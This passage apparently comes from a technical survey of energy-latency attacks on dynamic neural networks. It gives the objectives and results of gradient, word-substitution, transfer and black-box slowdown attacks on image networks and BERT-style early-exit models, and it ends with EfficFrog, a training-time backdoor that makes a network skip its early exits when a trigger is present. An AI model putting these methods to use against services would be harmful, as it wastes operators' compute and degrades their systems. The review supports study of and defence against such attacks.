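Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, describe ILFO's objective as a balance between keeping the change to the image small and moving the intermediate outputs towards the values they would have if every layer ran. For gates with scores $G_i$ and a threshold $\tau$, this amounts to choosing an altered image $x'$ that minimises

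$$\gamma\,\|x' - x\|_2^2 \;-\; \sum_i \min\big(G_i(x'),\, \tau\big)$$

where $x$ is the original image. Each closed gate lowers the total as its score rises. Once the score reaches $\tau$, raising it further brings no benefit, so the attack can concentrate on the gates that are still closed. The constant $\gamma$ sets how heavily the attack penalises visible changes, and there is no fixed perturbation budget.

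ILFO optimises an unrestricted variable $w$ and computes the image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, so pixel values always stay between 0 and 1.

Haque and colleagues reported that ILFO restored up to 100% of the saved FLOPs. In later tests on ImageNet, it restored an average of 81% for SkipNet after supervised pre-training and 91% for SACT, the residual network that halts separately at each position in the image. For SACT, the attacker has to lower the halting scores instead of raising them. Pixel values typically changed by about half a level on the 0–255 scale, much less than the common limit of 8 levels.

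### GradAuto corrects the size and direction of the gradient

ILFO was much less effective on a SkipNet that had been through both stages of training, restoring only 47% of the computation saved by skipping on ImageNet. *GradAuto*, by Pan, Zheng and colleagues, traced much of the difficulty to two problems with the gradient.

The gradient's size varies too much. When a gate opens, its block joins the calculation and the gradient can suddenly become much larger. The signal from a firmly closed gate is almost forty times weaker than from one at its threshold, because a sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 where its output is 0.5 but only 0.0066 where its output is 0.0067. GradAuto prevents the sudden jumps by dividing the loss by the length of its gradient and multiplying it by a constant $K$.

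The gradients of different gates can also conflict. A change that opens one gate may close another, and the attack can switch back and forth between them without ever opening both. Let $u$ be the change to the image that most quickly raises the scores of closed gates, and $v$ the one that most quickly raises the scores of open gates. If $u$ and $v$ point in partly opposite directions, GradAuto replaces $u$ with

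$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

For example, in a picture with only two pixel values, $u$ might be (−0.6, 0.8) and $v$ might be (1, 0). Moving the picture along $u$ would lower the open gates' combined score. The correction gives $u' = (0, 0.8)$, which still raises the closed gates' scores and, for a small enough step, leaves the open gates' combined score unchanged.

On the fully trained SkipNet, correcting the direction alone raised the share restored from 47% to 52%, correcting the size alone raised it to 87%, and correcting both raised it to 89%. Reinforcement learning may push more gates to extreme scores, where the slope is small. This would explain both ILFO's weaker results and the benefit of correcting the size.

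With a smaller $K$, GradAuto still restored 71% of the computation that skipping had saved, while typically changing pixel values by only about a thirtieth of a level. But image files normally store whole levels, so saving the altered image would probably erase most of that change.

### GradMDM concentrates on gates that are almost open

Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *GradMDM*, kept the correction for conflicting directions but dealt with the gradient's size differently. Their attack gives priority to gates that are already close to their thresholds, replacing the sum of scores in the objective with

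$$-\sum_i \min\big(G_i(x'),\, \tau\big)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

Suppose two closed gates have scores of 0.4 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, and the attack can raise the scores by only 0.1 in total without making the change too visible. Splitting the increase equally gives 0.45 and 0.25, so neither gate opens. Adding all of it to the first score gives 0.5, which opens that gate. With $\alpha = 4$, the slope at 0.4 is eight times the slope at 0.2, which steers the attack towards the gate it can open.

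The three attacks restored these shares of the saved computation, according to the *GradAuto* and *GradMDM* papers:

| Network | Dataset | ILFO | GradAuto | GradMDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, supervised stage only | CIFAR-10 | 84% | 100% | 99% |
| SkipNet, supervised stage only | ImageNet | 81% | 100% | 99% |
| SACT | CIFAR-10 | 72% | 100% | 99% |
| SACT | ImageNet | 91% | 100% | 99% |
| SkipNet, both stages | CIFAR-10 | 5% | – | 30% |
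| SkipNet, both stages | ImageNet | 47–50% | 89% | 73% |

GradMDM is the later attack, but its published results on the fully trained SkipNet for ImageNet are weaker than GradAuto's. At one setting, GradAuto restored 85% with a typical change of about a tenth of a level, while GradMDM restored 73% with about a third of a level. Pan and colleagues compared GradMDM with ILFO but not with GradAuto, so differences in the experiments may explain the gap.

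How much an attack increases computation depends on how much the network had saved, as well as the share of that computation the attack restores. On ImageNet, the SkipNet with only supervised training had saved 15%, so restoring all of it multiplies the computation by 1.18. The fully trained version had saved 30%, so restoring only 89% of that multiplies the computation by 1.38.

Attacking the gates can also change the network's answers. GradMDM cut the accuracy of the fully trained SkipNet from 76.9% to 23.1%, even though its objective did not include the label. When Pan and colleagues added a term that rewarded correct classification, accuracy returned to 76.9% and the share restored fell only from 73.4% to 73.2%.

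These attacks are also fast. On one graphics processor, GradMDM took 100 steps and a little over a second per image, compared with 300 steps and about two seconds for ILFO. The attacks also work on gates that switch individual channels on and off within each layer, as ManiDP's do. ManiDP had saved 49% of the computation on ImageNet, and GradAuto restored all of it, almost doubling the computation.

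### Keeping every token in a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and treats each one as a token. With 16 × 16 squares, a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 tokens, and the model adds one more to collect information for the final classification. Attention compares every token with every other, so dropping unimportant tokens can save a lot of work. Three methods do this in different ways:

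- A-ViT applies adaptive computation time to each token, dropping it once its halting scores add up to the threshold. Each score comes from a single number in the token's internal data, which the model passes through a sigmoid.
- ATS scores tokens by how much attention the classification token gives them. It takes evenly spaced samples from the running total of these scores and discards duplicates. If one token has most of the attention, many samples land on it and few other tokens remain.
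- AdaViT places a small decision network at each block after the first. It chooses which tokens and which parts of the block to run.

*DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate attack objective for each method. For A-ViT, the attack pushes the running totals of halting scores towards zero. For ATS, it spreads scores evenly over the tokens, and for AdaViT, it pushes every decision towards "run". A further term keeps the classifier's output close to its original value. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 16/255 and uses a separate perturbation for each image.

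These are the results for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer that uses 4.6 billion FLOPs when it keeps every token:

| Method | Normal FLOPs (billions) | FLOPs under attack (billions) | Share of saving restored | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 100% | 1.29 |
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 74% | 1.36 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 44% | 1.45 |

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less, while computation rose by 29%, 36% and 45%. In their survey, Gu and colleagues mistakenly report the shares of saved computation that were restored as increases in total computation. AdaViT had the lowest share restored but the largest increase, because it had saved the most.

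Yehezkel and colleagues suggest that A-ViT is the most vulnerable because its decision depends on a single number, while AdaViT's decision networks are harder to fool. AdaViT may also have been less affected because, in their measurements, it used no tokens in three of its twelve blocks even on ordinary images, and the attack couldn't reactivate those blocks. In the other nine, the attack raised token use to its maximum. In practice, then, the attack can't make AdaViT do as much computation as the full network.

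Images that normally needed little computation were easier to attack. With ATS, the attack raised average computation from 2.7 billion to 4.2 billion FLOPs for images that normally needed less, but only from 3.3 billion to 3.9 billion for those that needed more.

Hardware measurements were possible only for ATS, because the other two implementations set dropped tokens to zero but still processed them. On an RTX 3090 GPU, the attack raised ATS's energy use per image by 73%, from 2,663 to 4,595 millijoules. That is about 1.5 times the 3,020 millijoules used by the same transformer without ATS.

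The attack increased ATS's running time by only 8%, from 12.8 to 13.8 milliseconds. The static model took 10.9 milliseconds, so ATS was slower even without an attack, partly because choosing the tokens takes time.

### One patch for every image

Perturbing each image separately requires access to it after the camera captures it and before the model processes it. Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues argue in *SlowFormer* that such access is impossible in many applications. They instead trained a single patch that raises computation on any image. They digitally pasted the patch, which measured 64 × 64 pixels (8% of the image), into the top-left corner. After each training step, they rounded its colours to the 256 levels that an image file can store.

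On small vision transformers like those tested in *DeSparsify*, the patch restored 99% of the computation that A-ViT had saved, 60% for ATS and 40% for AdaViT. *DeSparsify* reports slightly higher shares. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) suggests that this is because a separate perturbation can adapt to each image, while a universal patch has to work on all of them.

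Patches covering less than 8% of the image could also work. On a smaller version of A-ViT, a patch covering 2% of the image restored 90% of the computation the model had saved, and one covering 0.5% restored 27%. The 2% patch worked equally well in five randomly chosen positions. A patch in one corner can affect the whole image because attention lets every token use information from every other token.

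The patch usually ruined the model's answers. Accuracy on the smaller A-ViT fell from 71.4% to 4.7%, which an operator would soon notice. When Navaneet and colleagues trained a patch to preserve accuracy as well, it restored 92% of the computation the model had saved and left accuracy at 68.5%.

Patches with random colours had almost no effect on computation. Patches designed only to cause wrong answers usually reduced it, possibly because they drew attention away from the rest of the image and led the model to drop more tokens. Veit and Belongie had similarly found that an attack meant to change ConvNet-AIG's predicted label had almost no effect on its gates.

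The largest increase came from the smaller A-ViT on CIFAR-10, which normally used only 0.11 billion of a possible 1.26 billion FLOPs because it dropped most tokens by the second layer. The patch raised this to 0.58 billion, more than five times the usual amount, although it undid only 41% of the saving. Navaneet and colleagues calculated FLOPs and did not measure power, so the increase in energy use could be smaller or larger.

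### Static image classifiers have less computation to restore

A static network has no skipped layers to switch on, but some chips still use less energy on some inputs because they skip multiplications by zero. Many networks produce these zeros with an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2021, are inputs designed to increase energy use. On image classifiers, they produce fewer zeros, so the chip skips fewer multiplications.

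*The SkipSponge Attack* (2024) reports that this kind of attack increased energy use by at most 3% in the image classifiers tested, although it can greatly increase the energy use of language models. According to Gu and colleagues, this later study could not reproduce the original results for image classifiers.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that the possible increase depends on how many zeros the network normally produces, and that the attack needs hardware designed to exploit them. Standard graphics-processor code generally performs the multiplications even when the numbers are zero, so the attacker has almost no skipped work to restore.

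## How can an input be made to miss every early exit?

A multi-exit network stops at the first intermediate classifier whose confidence in its answer is high enough. To slow the network down, an attacker has to keep every classifier's confidence low or make the classifiers give different answers. Attackers who know the weights of an image classifier can do this to almost every image without visible changes. Text models are vulnerable too, but the changes are usually easier to notice.

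### The exit rule and its threshold

Let $F_i(x)$ be the list of class probabilities that exit $i$ outputs for input $x$. A confidence rule stops at the first exit where the highest probability passes a threshold:

$$\max_j F_i^{(j)}(x) > T_i$$

An entropy rule measures how widely the probabilities are spread and stops at the first exit where the spread is small enough:

$$-\sum_j F_i^{(j)}(x)\,\log F_i^{(j)}(x) < T_i$$

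With ten classes, an exit that gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.50. An exit that gives every class 0.1 fails both tests, because its entropy is 2.30, the highest possible, and its confidence is 0.1, the lowest possible.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) presented DeepSloth, an early attack on multi-exit networks, in *A Panda?*. They attacked three ordinary image networks, VGG-16, MobileNet and ResNet-56, after adding exits that used a confidence rule. They also attacked MSDNet, which is designed around early exits and used an entropy rule.

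Hong and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out images, choosing those that saved the most computation while keeping accuracy within 5% of the network's best. A looser setting allowed a drop of 15%. The results below use the 5% setting unless stated otherwise.

### Efficacy

To compare networks with different numbers of exits, Hong and colleagues defined a measure called efficacy. They plotted the share of inputs that have finished against the share of the full network's cost spent so far, and took the area under the curve. If $C$ is the cost of an input as a fraction of the full cost, the area is

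$$\int_0^1 P(C \le c)\,dc = 1 - \mathbb{E}[C]$$

Efficacy is therefore the average share of computation that the exits save. For example, if half the inputs finish after 25% of the full computation, a quarter after 50% and a quarter after 100%, the average is 50% and the efficacy is 0.5. Hong and colleagues estimated the area by joining the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives a slightly higher figure. With 14 evenly spaced exits, the difference is less than 0.04.

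### A confidently wrong exit is still an exit

Attacks designed to cause wrong answers often make a multi-exit network faster. Hong and colleagues tested a version of a standard gradient attack that tries to cause errors at all the exits together. On CIFAR-10, it cut accuracy to between 1% and 10% but raised efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85 on VGG-16, from 0.83 to 0.93 on MobileNet and from 0.52 to 0.82 on ResNet-56. By these figures, ResNet-56 used less than half as much computation as it did on ordinary images.

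The attack made the exits assign high confidence to the wrong class, and the exit rule checks only confidence. The effect of a version that targets only the last classifier is less certain, because Hong and colleagues give its efficacy on VGG-16 as 0.55 in one table and 0.79 in another.

### Pushing every exit towards a uniform prediction

DeepSloth changes the target of the attack from a wrong class to no class in particular. It repeatedly adjusts the perturbation $v$ by

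$$v \leftarrow \Pi\Big(v - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_v \sum_{i<K} \mathcal{L}\big(F_i(x+v),\,\bar y\big)\Big), \qquad \bar y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{m}$$

- The target $\bar y$ gives each of the $m$ classes the same probability.
- The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which here equals $-\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \log F_i^{(j)}$. With ten classes, it is 4.15 for the prediction with a confidence of 0.91 and falls to its minimum of 2.30 when the prediction is uniform.
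- The sum runs over all the early exits, because a single confident one would stop the computation.
- The attack takes 30 steps of size $\alpha = 0.002$, and $\Pi$ limits the change to any pixel value to 0.03, close to the common budget of 8/255.

The published formula adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, but the loss has to fall for the predictions to become uniform.

These are the efficacies on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in brackets:

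| Network | No attack | One perturbation per image | One per class | One for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.77 (88%) | 0.01 (13%) | 0.47 (35%) | 0.62 (65%) |
| MobileNet | 0.83 (87%) | 0.01 (12%) | 0.60 (30%) | 0.73 (61%) |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 (87%) | 0.00 (19%) | 0.23 (33%) | 0.35 (63%) |
| MSDNet | 0.89 (85%) | 0.06 (17%) | 0.82 (32%) | 0.85 (65%) |

When Hong and colleagues perturbed each image separately, almost none exited early. Average computation on VGG-16 rose from about 23% of the full network's to 99%, roughly a fourfold increase. Looser thresholds gave no real protection, since efficacy under the 15% setting fell from 0.89 to 0.04. The type of limit on the perturbation mattered more. When they limited the overall size of the change to the image instead of the largest change to any pixel value, VGG-16 kept an efficacy of 0.12 or 0.22, depending on how they measured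 the size.

The large fall in accuracy is a side effect, because the objective doesn't include the final classifier. To preserve accuracy, Hong and colleagues changed the target to slightly favour the correct class. With ten classes, an attacker might aim for a probability of 0.19 on the correct class and 0.09 on each of the others, which is still far too uncertain to trigger an exit. This version left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02. Favouring a wrong class instead gave 4% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.01.

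### Reusing one perturbation, and the cost of making many

A single perturbation for all images works much less well. On VGG-16 it raised average computation from about 23% to 38% of the full network's, and on MSDNet only from 11% to 15%. Random noise within the same budget lowered efficacy by at most about 3%, so the perturbation did exploit something that many images have in common. However, the perturbation tended to push images towards a few classes, such as birds, and a change that makes a dog look slightly like a bird may not do the same for a truck. This may be why separate perturbations for each class worked better.

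An attacker can save computation by reusing one perturbation on many images. DeepSloth altered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 44 seconds on one graphics processor, or 4.4 milliseconds each. But each of its 30 steps runs the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient, while a successful attack adds less than one forward pass to the victim's work, so an attacker who sends each image once does far more computation than the victim. A universal perturbation took about two seconds to make from 250 training images and works on any number of new ones. Hong and colleagues also tested perturbations made on a substitute model, as well as attacks on networks split between a small device and a server, where missing an exit means sending data over a connection.

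### Exits that wait for agreement

Confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an answer is right, particularly in early layers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, proposed an exit rule for text models that ignores it. Their method, PABEE, attaches a classifier to every layer and stops when enough classifiers in a row give the same answer. A counter keeps track of the agreement:

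$$\mathrm{cnt}_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{cnt}_{i-1} + 1 & \text{if layers } i \text{ and } i-1 \text{ predict the same label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model stops when the counter reaches a chosen number $t$, called the patience. If it never does, the last layer gives the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on ALBERT, a 12-layer model that reuses the same weights in every layer. The test tasks came from GLUE and included judging whether a film review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing. With a patience of 6, the model ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on the development data rose from 84.4 to 85.1. They also reported that it was more resistant to attacks on its accuracy, since a single classifier's error can't end the computation.

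The same rule makes the model easy to slow down. With a patience of 6, the earliest possible exit is layer 7. If layers 1 to 6 agree and layer 7 predicts something else, the counter returns to zero and can reach only 5 by layer 12, so that one disagreement forces the model to run all 12 layers. With a patience of 3, the attacker needs three disagreements, for example at layers 4, 7 and 10.

A patience of 6 also limits the amplification to 12/7, or about 1.7.

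DeepSloth doesn't directly optimize for disagreement between exits. In a two-label task, changing the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the prediction much less certain but leaves the label unchanged, so the counter of agreeing predictions still rises.

### Searching for words that delay the exit

Attacks on text search through replacements, because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. They usually estimate how much each word matters, then try replacing the most important ones with misspellings or similar words and keep the changes that raise a score. Three attacks published in 2023 follow this pattern but use different scores.

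SlowBERT, by Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), includes the exit position itself:

$$H = 100\,P - \mathcal{L}\big(F_P(x),\,\bar y\big)$$

Here $P$ is the layer where the model stops, and the second term measures how far that layer's prediction is from uniform. Because of the factor of 100, a later exit always scores higher. Exiting at layer 4 with a loss of 2.0 scores 398, while exiting at layer 3 with a loss of 1.2 scores 298.8. The second term ranks replacements that lead to the same exit, as most do. SlowBERT works for both confidence and patience rules without needing gradients.

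*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes SAME, an attack that uses gradients. It combines a loss that pushes the exits towards uniform predictions with one that pushes neighbouring exits to disagree. For the second loss, the attack assigns each layer a target label, working through the layers in order. The target is the layer's current top label, unless that matches the previous layer's target, in which case it is the layer's second-ranked label. If every layer predicts "positive" in a two-label task, the targets alternate between positive and negative.

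SAME also gives increasing weight to layers beyond the current exit, where the attacker still has to prevent early exits. In an ablation on a patience-based BERT model, the loss for disagreement cut the speedup on film reviews from 1.98 to 1.15, and the complete attack cut it to 1.08.

In *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) kept DeepSloth's uniform target for their attack, WAFFLE. They rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1 so that the search can stop once the predictions are uniform enough. They found that without a bound, the search kept replacing words until the text no longer resembled the original.

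### Slowdowns in text models

SlowBERT and SAME both attacked 12-layer models that classify film reviews from a dataset called SST-2. SAME's results are for the version that replaces whole words, with its reported speedups converted to layers:

| Attack | Model and exit rule | Average layers run before | Average layers run under attack | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowBERT | ALBERT, confidence above 0.9 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
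| SlowBERT | ALBERT, patience of 3 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| SlowBERT | ALBERT, patience of 7 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| SAME | BERT, entropy | 5.0 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| SAME | ALBERT, patience | 4.5 | 9.5 | 2.1 |

SlowBERT had the largest effect on the model that normally stopped earliest. The largest increase in computation that Zhang and colleagues report is a factor of 4.57, slightly below the 4.7 implied by their average exit positions.

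The same search with DeepSloth's objective moved the average exit only from layer 4.3 to 5.5 on ALBERT with a patience of 3. On BERT with the same patience, it had no effect in a task that compares two sentences, while SlowBERT moved the exit from layer 4.1 to 7.1.

Even with a uniform target, WAFFLE did well against patience-based exits. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, it cut PABEE's efficacy from 0.31 to 0.06. PABEE's patience of 6 may have helped the attack, because one disagreement between classifiers can then be enough to prevent an early exit. WAFFLE may also have benefited from being able to change both sentences in each pair, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed only the first.

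The quality of the underlying model also matters. Chen and colleagues found that on film reviews, the word attack cut the speedup of an entropy-based version of BERT from 2.40 to 1.10, but cut that of the RoBERTa version only from 2.31 to 1.63. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but had more training on more text. A larger model didn't help much, since SAME still removed 89% of the speedup from 24-layer BERT models.

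Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex exit rules are more vulnerable, but the evidence for this is weak. They found the largest drops in efficacy in PastFuture, which combines the predictions of earlier exits with estimates of what later ones will predict. On QNLI its efficacy fell from 0.50 to 0.07. But PastFuture had also saved the most computation before the attack, and on all five tasks where they tested both methods, it kept at least as much efficacy under attack as PABEE did.

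Ordinary attacks on accuracy have more varied effects on text models than on the image networks. One of them raised RoBERTa's speedup from 2.09 to 6.48 on a task of matching duplicate questions, a clear case of the model exiting early with confident but wrong answers. TextFooler, which WAFFLE builds on, barely changed the efficacy of an entropy-based BERT model on QNLI, from 0.35 to 0.33, but cut efficacy on PastFuture from 0.50 to 0.19. An attack that changes the label at some layers but not others can keep an agreement rule from being met, even if it wasn't designed to.

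### How visible the changes are

SlowBERT changed an average of 7 to 12 characters per film review, depending on the exit rule. In one example that moved the exit from layer 3 to layer 12, "laced with humor" became "laecd with humod" and "women" became "wonen". A reader would still understand the review but would notice the mistakes. ALBERT's accuracy fell from around 90% on the original reviews to 64% on the altered ones.

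SAME could change up to 10% of the words. When limited to 3%, it still removed 59% to 71% of the computational saving, averaged over the GLUE tasks. In one review, changing "but" to "bujt" hid the contrast between two clauses, which the early layers needed to reach a prediction. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means the same, averaged 0.96 between the original and altered reviews for character changes and 0.89 for word changes. Chen and colleagues concede that the changes may still be noticeable.

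WAFFLE substitutes real words, which a spelling checker would accept, but the results often read badly. It changed "Ms Stewart, the chief executive" to "Lena Stewart, the chief execute". Some replacements also change the correct answer. One of the tasks asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and WAFFLE turned "I'll work on it if I can" into "I'll task on it if me can". Part of the reported accuracy loss on that task therefore comes from labels that are no longer correct.

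The share of words changed did not predict how much later the model stopped. When Coalson and colleagues examined 100 of the most effective texts from one task, 84% had a subject and verb that didn't agree and 31% had a changed name. They suggest that such texts are unlike anything in BERT's training data, which makes its predictions less confident. Texts from ordinary attacks contained similar mistakes but caused little slowdown, so bad grammar alone doesn't explain the effect.

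They also looked for one word that would slow the model on any text. The best of 1,000 random candidates was "unable", which they put at the start of every film review. It reduced efficacy by 9%, and repeating it three times reduced efficacy by 18%.

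## What can an attacker do without the weights, or by tampering with training?

Most of the attacks on image networks described so far assume a white-box attacker, but companies that run a model for customers usually keep its weights secret. The assumption is more realistic for models that anyone can download, because an attacker can prepare inputs on a public copy and send them to a service that runs the same model.

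An attacker who can't see a model's weights can craft a perturbation on a substitute model, which may transfer to the target, or measure the target's time or energy use and search for inputs that increase it. Someone who trains or supplies the model can instead build the slowdown into its weights.

### Perturbations made on a substitute

Hong and colleagues tested whether DeepSloth, which pushes every exit towards a uniform prediction, still works when the attacker's model differs from the victim's. They used a substitute model to alter CIFAR-10 images, without querying the victim, and then ran the images through the victim. The table shows the average share of computation that the victim saved.

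| Difference between the models | Substitute | Victim | Saving before | Saving under attack | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | MSDNet | VGG-16 | 77% | 63% | 88% → 78% |
| Architecture | VGG-16 | MSDNet | 89% | 87% | 85% → 73% |
| Substitute trained on part of the victim's data | VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 77% | 43–66% | 88% → 72–81% |
| Substitute trained for another task (CIFAR-100) | VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 77% | 63% | 88% → 83% |
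| Kind of gate | MSDNet | SkipNet | about 50% | about 32% | about 94% → 37% |

With the victim's own weights, DeepSloth cut the VGG-16 network's saving to 1%, which multiplied its computation by about 4.3. Without them, attack images made on another network, MSDNet, multiplied it by only 1.6, about as much as a single perturbation for all images did when the attacker had the weights.

In the tests with partial data, the attacker had 10%, 25% or 50% of the victim's training images. Hong and colleagues list four savings for these three cases: 66%, 50%, 45% and 43%. The fourth may be for a substitute trained on all the data. If so, even an attacker with the right architecture and the full training set did much worse than one with the weights.

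Transfer between architectures worked in only one direction. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because the substitute has to use its early exits effectively, as MSDNet does. However, MSDNet may be hard to slow with a perturbation that isn't closely fitted to both the model and the image, since a universal perturbation barely slowed it even when made with its own weights.

The result for SkipNet is the most surprising, because SkipNet has none of the intermediate classifiers that DeepSloth targets. The altered images removed about 36% of SkipNet's computational saving and multiplied its computation by about 1.4. Exits and skip gates may therefore respond to some of the same features. An image that lowers an exit's confidence may also resemble the dark or blurry images on which SkipNet runs more blocks.

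This was one experiment, with one pre-trained SkipNet, one substitute and one dataset. Hong and colleagues did not check whether random noise or an ordinary attack on accuracy would have the same effect on SkipNet. That check matters because the images also cut SkipNet's accuracy to 37%, so they may have disrupted the network generally.

### A larger test found little transfer

*EREBA* (Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer between more pairs of models, using ILFO on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The four networks were two versions of BlockDrop, which skips blocks, and two multi-exit networks, BranchyNet and RANet. Each could serve as the substitute for the other three, which gave 12 pairs.

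They applied two criteria to each pair of substitute and target models. More than half of the altered images had to raise the target's computation, and the target's average proportional increase had to be more than half the substitute's. Only four pairs met both criteria, and in all four the substitute was a version of BlockDrop.

Images made on the multi-exit networks had almost no effect on BlockDrop. Across the four such pairs, the average change in BlockDrop's computation ranged from a slight fall to a rise 3% as large as the one on the substitute. Transfer in the same direction, from early exits to skipped blocks, had worked against SkipNet.

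Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. DeepSloth can use its whole perturbation budget, while ILFO is designed to find the smallest change that works on the substitute, which leaves less margin when the target is a different network. BlockDrop also makes its decisions in a separate policy network, whereas SkipNet's gates use data from inside the main network. There is therefore little evidence that all gates share a weakness.

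### EREBA learns to predict energy use

Because substitutes worked poorly, Haque and colleagues trained a model to predict the target's energy use. Their method, EREBA, relies on each extra block using a similar amount of energy, so the total rises in steps as more blocks run. An attacker can measure this total without seeing the gates.

Haque and colleagues first collected measurements by running the target 20 times on each of 50,000 training images, a million runs in total. They used a Jetson TX2, a small computer for embedded devices. For each image, they discarded readings more than 50% above the median and averaged the rest.

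They then trained an estimator, a 110-layer residual network with a single output, to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[F(x_i) - \mathrm{EST}(x_i)\big]^2$$

where $F(x_i)$ is the measured energy for image $x_i$ and $\mathrm{EST}(x_i)$ is the prediction. The attacker has the estimator's weights and can compute its gradient, even though the target's gradient is unavailable. EREBA uses that gradient to choose a change $\delta$ that minimises

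$$\|\delta\| - c\,\mathrm{EST}(x + \delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much visible change the attacker accepts to raise the predicted energy. For each image, the attacker runs 500 steps on the estimator and makes no further queries to the target.

Haque and colleagues compared EREBA with two simpler methods. One trained a BlockDrop network to imitate the target's labels on the 50,000 images and then attacked it with ILFO. The other applied common distortions, such as slight blur or snow, and kept the kind that worked best on each target. These are the average amplification factors for measured energy:

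| Target | Dataset | EREBA | ILFO on a substitute | Best common distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockDrop | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| BranchyNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| RANet | CIFAR-10 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 15.8 |
| BlockDrop | CIFAR-100 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| BranchyNet | CIFAR-100 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| RANet | CIFAR-100 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 0.7 |

The substitute model did better than EREBA on BlockDrop, but only because it had the same architecture as the target. On RANet with CIFAR-10, slightly blurring the images raised energy use more than EREBA did, so an attacker would not have needed the million measurements. The same kind of distortion failed on CIFAR-100, where it often lowered energy use.

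These factors are higher than an attacker should expect on typical inputs, because Haque and colleagues chose test images on which the target normally saved a lot of energy.

EREBA can also produce images of pure noise, for attackers who don't care how the input looks. On CIFAR-10, these images raised the factors to 2.0 for BlockDrop, 6.3 for BranchyNet and 19.5 for RANet. On CIFAR-100, noise worked less well against RANet than small changes to real images, with a factor of 5.8. RANet confidently classified the noise as a road or a shrew and stopped early.

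The measurements also required favourable conditions. Haque and colleagues fixed the processor's speed, closed other programs and read the board's power sensors. An attacker who owns a device that runs the target could do the same, even if the manufacturer had encrypted the weights. A customer of a remote service can't measure its energy use, so they have to rely on response time.

### Searching by response time

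The original work on sponge examples included a black-box attack that used response time directly. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe it as a genetic algorithm that keeps the slowest inputs from each round, combines and alters them, and times the results. The attack needs neither gradients nor a substitute model, but it has to query the target in every round.

The attack relies on the assumption that sending the input takes negligible time compared with processing it. This may be false for a small image network. Hong and colleagues estimated that a round trip to a nearby cloud server takes about 11 milliseconds, while their MSDNet needed about 10 milliseconds to process an image from Tiny ImageNet.

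An attacker can subtract a constant delay, and can average out random variation by making more queries. Batching is harder to correct for because one customer's response time then depends partly on other customers' inputs.

Some attackers also want the network's answer to stay correct. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe a two-stage attack by Krithivasan and co-authors. The first stage uses a substitute model to make an image that is slow to process. The second stage restores the original label, using gradients estimated from the target model's responses to slightly different inputs.

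### A backdoor that slows the model on command

An attacker who controls training can plant a weakness in the model instead of searching for one after it is finished. Gu and colleagues treat tampering with training as another way to cause the same heavy computation that an altered input causes. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, usually a wrong answer, that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern on an image.

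*The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents EfficFrog, a backdoor attack that slows down a multi-exit network by making it skip its early exits on images that carry the trigger.

The attacker starts with a clean model and designs one pattern, confined to a small square of the image, that makes the exits as uncertain as possible. The attacker then retrains the model to strengthen this effect, using the loss

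$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F_i(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} d_i\,\big\|F_i(x \oplus r) - U\big\|$$

The first sum trains every exit to classify ordinary images correctly. In the second, $x \oplus r$ is an image with the trigger $r$, and $U$ gives every class the same probability. The weight $d_i$ is the share of the network beyond exit $i$. Exits after 25%, 50% and 75% of the network would have weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Early exits get the largest weights because later exits have no effect once the model has stopped.

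Chen and colleagues added the trigger to 5%, 10% or 15% as many images as the training set held. These are their results on CIFAR-10, compared with BadNets, an ordinary backdoor that changes the label:

| Network | Blocks run on triggered images, BadNets (5%) | EfficFrog (5%) | EfficFrog (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.02 | 3.42 | 4.10 |
| MobileNet | 1.01 | 2.92 | 3.74 |
| ResNet-56 | 1.06 | 4.04 | 4.48 |

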